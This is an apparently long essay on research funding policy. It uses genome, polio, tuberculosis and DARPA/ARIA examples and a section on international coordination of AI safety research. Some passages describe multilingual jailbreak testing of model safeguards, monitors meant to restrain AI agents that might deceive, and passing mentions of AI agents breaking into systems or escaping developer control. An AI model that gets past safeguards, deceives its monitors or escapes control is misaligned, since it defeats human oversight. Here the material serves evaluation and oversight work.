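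Coordination takes staff time. If a funder pays only for experiments, investigators have to coordinate in hours they would rather spend on research, and they will probably coordinate too little. The Gates Foundation avoided part of this problem by giving its central facilities their own grants.

### When to keep groups apart

Independent groups are most useful when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose a funder can back one approach that has a 20% chance of success, or four different approaches that each have a 20% chance. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is:

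- 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

This advantage disappears if all four groups rely on the same mistaken assumption, or if the funder divides its budget so finely that no group can finish the job. If each small group had only a 2% chance of success, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one would succeed, and one well-funded programme with a 20% chance would be better. The small COVID-19 trials had this weakness, because many doctors tested the same drug independently but few had enough patients to learn whether it worked.

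Competition can also make people work faster. In May 1998 the founders of Celera announced that it would sequence the human genome sooner and more cheaply than the public project, using the shotgun method. The public project gave its five largest centres the lead. Early in 1999, with less than 15% of the genome done, it decided to bring its first draft forward by 18 months. By January 2000 its 20 centres were reading 1,000 bases a second. They completed the draft that June and finished the project in 2003, more than two years early.

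The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Managing "Big Science"* lists competition as one of five reasons for the Human Genome Project's success, with a clear goal, flexible organisation, political support and leadership. California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams* cites a New York Times report that the rivalry with Celera had been very beneficial overall. But this is one case, and other explanations are possible. Sulston and others had been asking for a faster schedule since the mid-1990s, and better machines arrived at about the same time. Celera also used the public project's data, so the two efforts were never fully independent. The rivalry could have ended badly, because Celera's announcement led to calls for Congress to stop funding the public project.

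Independent groups can also check each other's results. RECOVERY and Solidarity both found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among patients hospitalized with COVID-19, and doctors could trust the answer more because two teams had reached it separately. Such repetition is worth funding when a mistake would affect many people and each study is large enough to give a reliable answer by itself.

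A funder should therefore prefer parallel groups while the method is uncertain, provided it can afford to fund each one properly. It can still ask them to send results to a common laboratory, as the AIDS vaccine teams did, because groups can use the same test while pursuing different ideas. One coordinated programme makes more sense when the method is known and the work is too big for any single group, or when the question can only be answered by studying a very large number of patients.

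A funder can spread work across many centres early in a project and concentrate it later. The genome funders paid about a dozen centres for pilot projects before they knew how to sequence human DNA cheaply, and the centres tried different ways to improve the methods. Once the methods worked, the funders gave more of the work to the centres that had done best. A funder that plans to do the same should tell its grantees at the start how it will choose between them, because laboratories that expect to compete for the next grant have a reason to keep their best techniques to themselves.

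## Coordinating AI safety research across countries

By late 2026, governments, companies and philanthropists had set up several arrangements for coordinating AI safety research. In most of them, the participants share only one part of the work. None is as large or as closely coordinated as the Human Genome Project, in which 20 centres divided up one job and followed one set of rules.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share |
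|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 16 public, philanthropic and company funders, led from Britain | A call for proposals and its reviewers |
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the European Union | Methods for testing AI systems |
| LawZero | Canada and Germany | The cost of one research institute |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies | A summary of the evidence |
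| Singapore Consensus | Researchers from 13 countries | A list of research problems |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Talks and a channel for AI incidents |

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science ministry, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists two Canadian research bodies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the founding partners. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and three smaller funders joined later, and total funding had reached £27 million by February 2026.

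The Alignment Project's initial £15 million was a lot of money when the fund began. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects by Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, at about $12 million. A year later Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's enlarged total.

The fund's research agenda, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, starts from two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The institute then breaks these into questions for particular disciplines, so that a cryptographer or an economist can find the ones their training might help answer.

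Funding established scientists to apply their existing tools to AI is a cheap way to bring them in, because they are reluctant to move far from their past work, as Myers found in biomedicine. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour, won a grant to apply their tools to AI systems, including systems that developers build to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce.

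The fund does less for beginners. It doesn't pay for training, and applicants who can't show a record of relevant research are less likely to succeed.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects).

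The timetable gave reviewers about a week to choose a shortlist after applications closed on 10 September 2025. Each application could include up to 1,200 words on the problem, the planned results and the budget, so 800 applications could have totalled nearly a million words. Reviewers tend to agree more about weak proposals than strong ones, so a quick first cut may do little harm if it removes only the weak ones, but this one removed seven out of every eight applications.

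Reviewers judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether anyone could use the results) and the team's ability to deliver. An application had to pass all five criteria.

Each shortlisted team then worked for three or four weeks with a *research sponsor*, an expert from the institute who helped improve the proposal. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the final assessment panel, because they might argue for projects they had helped shape. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions.

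Money was also a constraint. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote that his team had found about 100 very promising applications and was £13 million to £17 million short. New funders had added £12 million by February, which covered most of that gap, but 41 of the shortlisted teams still received no funding.

The winners were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so applicants from at least 34 countries received no funding. Without the number of applications from each country, we can't tell whether reviewers favoured some countries or whether most of the strong applicants work in a few of them. The payment terms may also matter, because the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, which is harder for a small institution that can't cover salaries while it waits.

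### Who controls the money

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, so the funders haven't simply pooled their money. Some funders accept applications from companies and others don't. Universities and non-profits receive grants, while a company may get an investment in exchange for shares. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

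The partners therefore share applicants and reviewers but keep some control over what they pay for. This resembles the virtual common pots of European research agencies, except that applicants can come from any country. The three projects the institute highlighted in its announcement are all led from North America.

The Alignment Project does less to coordinate the research itself. The institute settles publication limits and cross-border data sharing case by case, whereas the genome centres agreed on a common rule for releasing data. A common rule would be hard to write for 60 projects in subjects as different as economics and learning theory, and it might not achieve much, because these projects don't produce pieces of one dataset. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, which is also a good reason to let the teams work separately.

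In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said that a second funding round would open that summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

The notice gives no reason. The team that ran the fund had lost several members to Resolution, including Irving, which may have made a second round harder to organise. If so, 16 funders had been relying on a few people in one government office. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and try again, and those who planned around a summer round now have to look for funding elsewhere.

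### When AI companies pay for safety research

Four of the 16 funders (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) develop or sell advanced AI. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, enough to fund roughly 12 average-sized projects.

A company might want to steer money towards research that makes its products more reliable and away from research that could show they shouldn't be on sale. It may not have to intervene, because grantmakers who hope for another donation from the company have a reason to avoid projects that would embarrass it.

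OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence how the institute selects projects, and only lets the fund support more proposals that experts have already vetted. The timing supports this, since the institute had received its applications and was due to finish its shortlist five months before it announced OpenAI's contribution. The non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant. The institute also says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

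These safeguards would protect a second round less well. Reviewers and applicants would know from the start that OpenAI was paying. Anthropic and Amazon were already partners when the first call opened, and the fund's rules let any partner use its own criteria. Outsiders could check for bias more easily if the institute published which funder paid for each project and which proposals each funder declined.

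Several advisers also have ties to AI companies or a grant recipient. Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which received one of the 60 grants. Advisers guide the fund's direction and a separate board chooses the projects, so these ties don't show that any adviser favoured their own organisation. The field is probably too small to form an expert board without such ties, but the institute could publish who recused themselves from which decisions.

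OpenAI justifies the fund by arguing that outside teams can test assumptions that company researchers don't share. That benefit disappears if those teams choose their topics to please the companies.

### The network of government AI institutes

Governments that test AI systems have a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

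The longer name describes the work better, because the network compares ways of testing AI systems and doesn't fund research on making them safe. It also fits a change in attitude among some governments. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in 2025, and the American member has also dropped "Safety" from its name.

In the network's first joint test, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Until institutes agree on the details of their methods, a government that receives two different scores for one model can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or from the laboratory that tested it.

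A larger exercise in 2025 tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts that asked for help with things like violent crime or tried to get past the models' safeguards. An AI judge and human reviewers both assessed the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some kinds of harm, than others. The AI judge's reliability compared with human review also varied by language and kind of harm.

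An unreliable judge can make a model look worse in one language than in another. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Kiswahili. The judge catches every harmful answer, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers in English and 15% in Kiswahili. Then:

- measured rate in English = 10% + (0.05 × 90%) = 14.5%
- measured rate in Kiswahili = 10% + (0.15 × 90%) = 23.5%

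A government that relied on the AI judge would conclude that the model was much more dangerous in Kiswahili. If human reviewers check a sample and find the judge's false-alarm rate, the institutes can correct the figure:

- true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

For Kiswahili, the calculation is (23.5% − 15%) ÷ 85%, which again gives 10%. Making the correction requires people who speak the language and understand the risk, so a wide membership helps the network measure better.

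AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to compare. The network's third exercise, also in 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking ability, and the institutes focused on problems of method rather than on the models' scores. One such problem is how many attempts an agent gets, because two laboratories that allow different numbers of attempts can report different results for the same agent without either making an error. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task each time, a laboratory that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one that allows ten independent attempts will record at least one success 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

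The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice. A common guide should make scores easier to compare, but members can choose whether to follow it. The Gates Foundation could require its HIV vaccine teams to use common laboratories because it paid them, but no single funder pays all ten members of this network.

### LawZero and the International AI Safety Report

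Canada and Germany have gone beyond sharing methods and are jointly funding an institute, LawZero. In September 2026 the non-profit, which Bengio launched in June 2025, announced C$300 million from the two governments, BetaKit reported. That is about six times the Alignment Project's first round. LawZero will use the money to hire scientists, open an office in Berlin and build its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian data-centre companies.

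LawZero's main project is "Scientist AI", a system intended to monitor and restrain AI agents. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a system that pursues its own aims would have more reason to deceive.

A single institute avoids much of the work of coordination because its staff don't need a treaty to share data or use the same test. But the two governments have put a lot of money into one broad approach, whereas the Alignment Project spread a much smaller sum over 60 teams.

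Governments still pursue national interests when they share an institute. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised the investment as "homegrown" and said it would help build safe AI "on Canadian terms". Germany gets an office and research staff, but the computers will be in Canada. If the governments later disagree about who may use LawZero's results, Canada may have the stronger position because it hosts the computers.

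Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, which appeared in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated members of its advisory panel, according to the report's official announcement (2026). China, which is outside the testing network, nominated a panel member for the first edition.

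The report summarises research on what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how well safeguards work. This helps coordination because officials and funders in different countries can start from the same account of the evidence, as the Singapore Consensus did. The report doesn't fund or assign any work. It also goes out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only five months after the second edition came out.

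Bengio is involved in nearly all of these arrangements. He advises the Alignment Project, founded LawZero, chairs the International AI Safety Report and helped write the Singapore Consensus. One well-connected scientist can prevent a lot of duplicated effort, but a funder that finds the same priorities in several of these documents shouldn't treat the documents as independent opinions.

### Obstacles that health researchers mostly don't face

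Malaria researchers in Kenya and London can grow the same strain of the parasite, but alignment researchers can't obtain copies of the leading AI models, because a few companies hold them and decide who gets access. The UK institute has priority access to top models and a research agreement with Google DeepMind, but its partners abroad and its own grantees may not get the same access.

Open-weight models partly solve this problem, because researchers in any country can repeat an experiment on the same model. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Open-weight models may now be close enough to closed ones for many experiments, but if a danger appears only in the most capable systems,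 researchers without access to them will learn about it late.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle. A published AI test can stop working because developers may train their next model on its questions, whereas the genome centres could publish a DNA sequence without making it less accurate. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI wrote with the US government's testing centre, the network's American member, is one test that has been kept private. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that governments can trust the results only if models have never seen the questions.

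Some AI safety findings are dangerous to publish. A detailed report on how a model helped someone make a toxic chemical would be useful to safety researchers in other countries, but also to anyone who wanted to poison people. Health agencies face this problem with a few pathogens, but most of what they learn about vaccines or heart disease is safe to publish.

Computing power is unevenly spread too. If the Alignment Project divided Amazon's £5 million of credits equally, each of the 60 projects would get about £83,000, which is useful for a university team but far too little to train a leading model. Computing is in one respect easier to share than a biology laboratory, because a researcher in Nairobi can use a machine in Montreal without travelling there, but the machine's owner can still cut off access.

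The last obstacle is rivalry between states that see advanced AI as a source of military and economic power. Some safety research can add to that power. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model a better product and perhaps a better weapon, so a government may not want a rival to have the method.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In an emergency, one government could use the channel to warn the other, for example, that an agent had escaped its developer's control and was attacking foreign computers. But neither the channel nor the dialogue funds joint experiments or gives scientists in one country access to the other's models, and researchers will learn little from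 the incidents unless the governments agree to publish what they find.

### What countries can share anyway

Theory is the easiest kind of research to share across countries. A mathematician trying to prove that a method of supervising AI systems works doesn't need a company's unreleased model, and colleagues anywhere can check the proof. OpenAI similarly says that companies are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while outsiders can pursue theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans. The danger is that independent researchers will be limited to theory, and only the companies will study the most capable systems.

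Testing software, test settings and experiments on open-weight models are also easy to share. Countries can divide some of this work. Kenya's institute, for example, is better placed than Britain's to find people who can judge whether a Kiswahili answer is harmful, and its corrections would help everyone who tests models in that language.

Tests for dangerous abilities need more care, but countries can compare results without sharing the questions. Each institute could run its own secret test on the same version of a model, with the same number of attempts and the same tools, and exchange only the scores. Suppose two institutes each rank five models by how much help the models give with chemical weapons. If the tests had nothing in common, the rankings would have only a one in 120 chance of matching. Matching rankings would therefore be good evidence that the tests measure something similar,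 although both could share a flaw.

The American and Chinese governments might not trust each other's test results for AI models, so a third country may have to do the testing. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the Astralis Foundation's 2026 call for proposals, worth about $10 million, covers what countries other than the United States and China can contribute. It suggests that they could evaluate models independently and serve as neutral parties who check whether states are keeping an agreement. For that to work, American and Chinese companies would both have to let the evaluator test models that they now keep from each other, and the evaluator would have to convince both governments that it wasn't passing on what it learned.

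## Setting milestones and deciding whether to continue

A funder eventually has to decide whether to keep paying its researchers, whether they share one institute or work in 60 separate teams. That decision is easier if the funder wrote down at the start what would count as success and what would make it stop. When a project is in trouble, the researchers want to keep their jobs and the official who chose it doesn't want to admit a mistake. Without a written standard, they can usually find a reason to continue.

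### A profile for a tuberculosis test

For a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test, the standard is often a *target product profile*, a list of the properties the product should have, with a minimum and an ideal value for each. The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first profiles for tuberculosis tests in 2014 to encourage new tests that would find people whose disease doctors were missing or diagnosing late (WHO, 2025). One profile described a cheap first test for deciding who needs a more accurate and expensive one. WHO revised the profiles for screening tests in 2025.

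| Property | Minimum | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with tuberculosis whom it detects | 90% | 95% |
| Share of people without tuberculosis whom it clears | 70% | 80% |
| Price | $2 | $1 |
| Time to a result | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |

A test that wrongly flags 30% of healthy people may still be useful. Suppose a health service wants to check 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, and the accurate test costs $10.

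| First test | People who need the accurate test | Total cost | Cases found | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | $100,000 | 100 | $1,000 |
| Meets the minimum | 3,060 | $50,600 | 90 | $562 |
| Meets the ideal | 2,075 | $30,750 | 95 | $324 |

A first test that only just met the minimum would nearly halve the cost of finding each case, though it would miss ten people. If it cleared 60% of healthy people instead of 70%, finding each case would cost $672, still much less than if everyone were given the accurate test. So a product below the minimum may still be useful, and someone has to judge where to set the minimum. WHO's experts used modelling to help set some of the values in a 2024 profile of tests that diagnose tuberculosis in local clinics. *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings* (Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues, 2025) presents this use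 of modelling as a new approach.

That profile replaced a ten-year-old one. In the meantime, developers had built tests that don't need sputum, which many patients struggle to cough up. Ten years is a long time to leave a standard unchanged, although the disease itself had changed little.

### Paying for a programme in phases

A product profile describes the finished product, so it is less useful for deciding whether to continue a project that is still years from having one. To make that decision, a funder can divide the project into phases and pay for each new phase only if the previous one went well.

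Suppose a project has three phases, which cost $1 million, $4 million and $15 million, and only one project in five has an idea that works. A review after the first phase stops half of the projects, and a second review stops the rest of those whose ideas don't work. Then:

- expected cost per project = $1 million + 0.5 × $4 million + 0.2 × $15 million = $6 million

With $60 million, the funder can start ten projects and expect two successes. If it committed the full $20 million to each project at the start, it could fund only three and expect 0.6 successes. Even if each review wrongly stopped a quarter of the good projects, the funder could still expect 1.1 successes.

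DARPA's programme managers generally set measurable targets, the "exams" in Heilmeier's last question, and judge whether each team has met them. *The DARPA Model* lists short-term funding to test promising ideas and a willingness to end failing projects among the agency's distinctive practices. Whole programmes typically last three to five years and then generally end, and past spending has no influence on whether DARPA starts another in the same area, according to the National Academies' *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005).

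The law requires programme directors at ARPA-E, the energy agency that Congress modelled on DARPA, to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies. The agency reviews each project's milestones every quarter, Executive Gov reports. Staff can also shrink or expand a project's budget or timetable instead of ending it, according to Goldstein and Kearney's *Know when to fold 'em* (2020).

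DARPA contracts out all its research. It loses little when it stops a project, because it can give the unspent money to another team. The scientists still work for their university or company, which has to find them other work or let them go, and this can be expensive. A laboratory that has lost staff this way may be more cautious about what it proposes next time.

ARIA also pays outside teams and asks all of them for quarterly updates. It tells them it treats a failed experiment as a lesson or a reason to change direction. It may end an agreement for other reasons, for example if a key scientist leaves and the team can't find an acceptable replacement (ARIA).

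At all three agencies, the person who helped choose a project usually also judges its progress. That person understands the work, but may be slow to see that the project was a bad choice.

### How polio surveillance supports a count of zero

The effort to eradicate polio has gone on too long for a single set of phases, and its funders have repeatedly had to decide whether to continue. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of WHO, other agencies and donors, began in 1988, when polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 children a year. Its most important measure is the number of cases, which has to reach zero and stay there.

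A country can report zero polio cases because it has none or because nobody is looking for them. The virus is also easy to miss, because it paralyses only about one in 200 people it infects. Health workers therefore report every child under 15 whose limbs suddenly become weak and floppy, whatever the suspected cause, and laboratories test the children's stools for poliovirus.

Other illnesses cause this kind of paralysis at a fairly steady rate, so the number of paralysed children without polio that health workers report shows how well they are searching. They should find at least one such child a year for every 100,000 children under 15, and at least two where the risk of polio is high. The second indicator is the share of paralysed children with adequate stool samples, which should be at least 80%. Adequate means two samples taken at least 24 hours apart, within 14 days of the start of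 paralysis, that reach the laboratory in good condition.

Take a province with five million children. Health workers there should report at least 50 cases of non-polio paralysis a year, but they report ten, so they are probably finding no more than a fifth of paralysed children. They get adequate samples from 60% of those they find. Then:

- chance of confirming any one case of polio = 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%
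- chance of reporting zero if five children have polio = 0.88⁵ = 53%

Suppose that health workers in the second province find every paralysed child and get adequate samples from 80%. The chance of missing all five cases falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A report of zero cases is therefore strong evidence that the second province has no paralytic polio, but very weak evidence for the first.

This calculation assumes that the children whom health workers miss are like the ones they find, which is often wrong. Nigeria's national indicators looked good in 2015, when WHO took the country off its list of polio-endemic countries after a year without a known case. In 2016 health workers found paralysed children in Borno, a state where the Boko Haram insurgency had kept them out of many areas. Genetic tests suggested that the virus had been spreading there unnoticed for about five years. National averages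 can't reveal such a gap, so the programme also examines the indicators district by district and tests sewage for the virus.

### The missed dates and the independent board

In 1988 health ministers set 2000 as the date for eradicating polio. The target date for certifying eradication was later set at 2005, then 2018, 2023 and the end of 2026. In 2024 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative moved it to the end of 2027, though its *Annual Report* still gives 2026. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reported 41 cases of wild polio in 2025, from 24 districts of Pakistan and Afghanistan, down from 99 cases in 49 districts in 2024 (EMPHNET's *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio*). There were only 12 cases in 2023, however. About one infection in 200 paralyses a child, so 41 cases imply about 8,000 infections. These counts exclude cases caused by poliovirus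 descended from the weakened virus in oral vaccine, and there were more of those than wild cases in both 2024 and 2025.

Since 2010 GPEI has had an Independent Monitoring Board, which assesses its progress but doesn't run any of its work. Sir Liam Donaldson, a former chief medical officer of England, chairs it. In 2011 the programme's official goal was still to stop polio transmission by the end of 2012, but the board said the programme was not on track. In 2012 health ministers declared polio eradication an emergency, as the board had urged.

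The Independent Monitoring Board has also questioned apparent success. Pakistan had only one case of wild polio in 2021, but the board's *The Glass Mountain* (2025) concluded that the country's apparent progress between 2021 and 2023 was probably a by-product of measures against Covid-19, according to Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’*. If so, the cause of the improvement was temporary, and Pakistan reported 74 cases in 2024. The board said that after 37 years and $22 billion, the traditional methods were bringing diminishing returns.

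GPEI welcomed the report and said it was planning ambitious changes to its operations (GPEI). The board can't compel GPEI to make these changes, and the programme has missed its targets despite candid reviews.

The $22 billion already spent can't be recovered, so it shouldn't influence whether donors continue. They should compare what the next billion dollars would achieve with what would happen if they stopped. GPEI has estimated that polio could paralyse 200,000 children a year within a decade if the effort failed. That estimate comes from the organisation seeking the money, but ending the polio effort would clearly do more damage than ending a DARPA project, which usually means a lost opportunity.

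### Whether milestones discourage risky research

Many scientists object that milestones push researchers towards safe, short projects. A team that has to report success every quarter has a reason to choose experiments it expects to work. The results of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long grants fit this objection, but the institute did not choose its scientists at random, so the results may partly reflect who it chose.

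Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso (2013) ran an experiment in which people managed a simulated lemonade stand and could keep adjusting a familiar strategy or try very different ones. Participants whose pay depended only on profits in the second half of the experiment explored more, and were more likely to find the best strategy, than those whose pay depended on profits throughout. Threatening to end the experiment early if profits were low discouraged exploration, but less so when participants were promised a payment if that happened. A lemonade stand is far simpler than a laboratory, but the experimenters assigned these terms at random, so the terms explain the differences in behavior.

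ARPA-E provides some evidence on the other side. In a separate study, Goldstein and Kearney found that the agency's programme directors tended to fund proposals that reviewers disagreed about, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called creative. Projects chosen this way did not do significantly worse in the short term. An agency with quarterly milestones can evidently still back unusual ideas. However, the study is about which proposals the directors picked, and the funded researchers may have become more cautious once the quarterly reviews began. Myers and Tham's survey on grant length also suggests that deadlines matter less than many scientists think.

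The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the threat of losing funding is a bigger problem than regular reporting. Funders can reduce that threat in several ways.

One option is to set milestones for what a team should learn, rather than what result it should get. If the milestone is "Show that the vaccine protects 80% of monkeys", a clear negative result counts as the team's failure. If it is "Find out by June whether the vaccine protects at least half of the monkeys", the team can succeed whatever the answer, and the funder gets the information it needs to decide on the next phase. The scientists may still lose the project, so a funder could also promise six months' salary to teams that give a clear answer and have to stop, much like the payment in the lemonade experiment.

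Funders can also let researchers revise the plan. ARIA originally expected that the mathematicians in its Safeguarded AI programme might take on a different problem every quarter or even every month, and it planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work.

A funder can also have someone other than the person who chose the project review it. The polio eradication programme has a monitoring board that reviews the whole programme, but a smaller funder could ask two outside scientists to read the milestones and the results once a year. They should see the milestones as the team first wrote them, because a team that can revise its plan can also lower its targets until it meets them.

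### How ARIA changed its Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that ARIA launched in 2024, has changed its plan more than once because AI systems improved faster than its staff expected. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI system act only within agreed limits (Dalrymple, 2024, *Safeguarded AI*). The gatekeeper would use a mathematical model of, say, a power grid to prove that the chance of serious harm was below a set level. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, divided the work into three parts, each meant to answer a particular doubt.

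| Part | Doubt | Original test of success | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can define safety in the real world mathematically | Experts who aren't mathematicians can model their own systems | Expanded this part |
| Machine learning | AI systems that provably meet such a definition can't compete | In simulation, a certified controller performs better and copes better with shocks than uncertified ones | Cancelled it in late 2025 |
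| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation runs one in practice | Moved the focus from physical infrastructure to cybersecurity |

For the machine-learning part, ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a single non-profit. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened on 25 June 2025. Applicants would propose technical milestones, agree a final version with ARIA and report every quarter until the end of 2027. Their work had to fit dated milestones in the other parts, such as ARIA's plan to narrow the areas of application to between two and four in July 2026.

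By 28 November ARIA had announced that it had stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations. He now thought many of the abilities the non-profit was meant to develop would soon appear in commercial models anyway. Shortly before the application deadline, he told colleagues he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

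The £18 million went to the tools instead. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, and those teams lost their chance at the main award. So did anyone else who had started an application, which could be up to 50 pages long. In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical infrastructure, but it let existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few of the best (ARIA).

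Stopping early was probably right if Dalrymple's forecast was correct, since ARIA would otherwise have paid for something AI companies were about to produce. The evidence he cited, from the evaluator METR, shows that models were getting better at long software tasks, but the non-profit was also supposed to get AI systems to reason reliably about probabilities and to produce safety guarantees. ARIA could check the forecast at the end of 2027 by testing whether commercial models meet the goals it had set for the cancelled part.

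ARIA also changed the programme's purpose. Dalrymple had hoped to persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026 (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*) that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with secure software. That may be a better use of the money, but the new projects could all succeed without answering the original question of whether an AI system can run a power grid with a proven level of safety. However, ARIA has kept the original plan online, so outsiders can compare it with the revised one.

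In its published account of the cancellation, ARIA mentions no outside reviewer and no preset rule for triggering it. But ARIA had asked applicants for most of the information needed to write such a rule. Applicants had to choose measures of progress, test existing tools on them, and predict how scores would rise over two years through their own work and through general improvements in AI. For a team that expected to raise a score from 20% to 70%, for example, the contract could have required ARIA to stop or redirect the work if a commercial model reached 60% without the team's help.

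### How often to review research on AI

ARIA's new cybersecurity projects have much shorter cycles. The teams use AI to write software and a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. This work is very slow for people, who needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. AI systems can now do much of the search for a proof, and a small, trusted program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI.

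ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets cycles of eight weeks. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, an independent "red team" spends one week trying to break it, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and agreeing a new target with ARIA. The attack is necessary because a proof covers only what is in the specification, which may be incomplete. ARIA chose short cycles so that the targets could keep up with what AI makes possible. It set aside £20 million, and by October 2026 it was funding eight projects (ARIA).

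How often a funder should review such work depends on how fast AI changes and how much a review costs. Suppose the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every six months.

| Time between reviews | Growth in task length between reviews | Share of working time, if each review takes two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 1.2 times | 25% |
| Six months | 2 times | 8% |
| One year | 4 times | 4% |
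| Three years | 64 times | 1% |

A three-year plan without reviews would be out of date by the time it ended. Reviewing the work every eight weeks avoids this but takes up a quarter of the team's time. Such frequent reviews are worthwhile for software that a red team can attack in a week, because the builders learn a lot from each attack. A mathematician working on a new theory might have nothing to show after eight weeks and would learn little from a review.

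Funders can also review different things at different intervals. A team's methods may need checking every two months, but its funding could be secure for a year, so that nobody loses their job over one bad result. The assumption behind the programme probably needs checking every three to six months, and whenever a new model passes a level that the funder wrote down in advance. ARIA's programme, for example, assumed that AI companies would not soon develop the same abilities. ARIA abandoned its machine-learning plan within five months of opening the call. With only an annual review, it might not have noticed the problem until after it had signed the £18 million contract.

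## Checking that a proxy measure tracks the outcome

If a funder's proxy measure is wrong, reviewing projects often and acting firmly on the results will reward the wrong projects sooner. Medicine has the most developed rules for checking proxies, partly because doctors who relied on a proxy gave many patients a drug that raised their risk of death.

### The heart drugs that passed the accepted test

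Medical researchers call such a proxy a *surrogate endpoint*, meaning a laboratory measurement or physical sign used in place of a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive.

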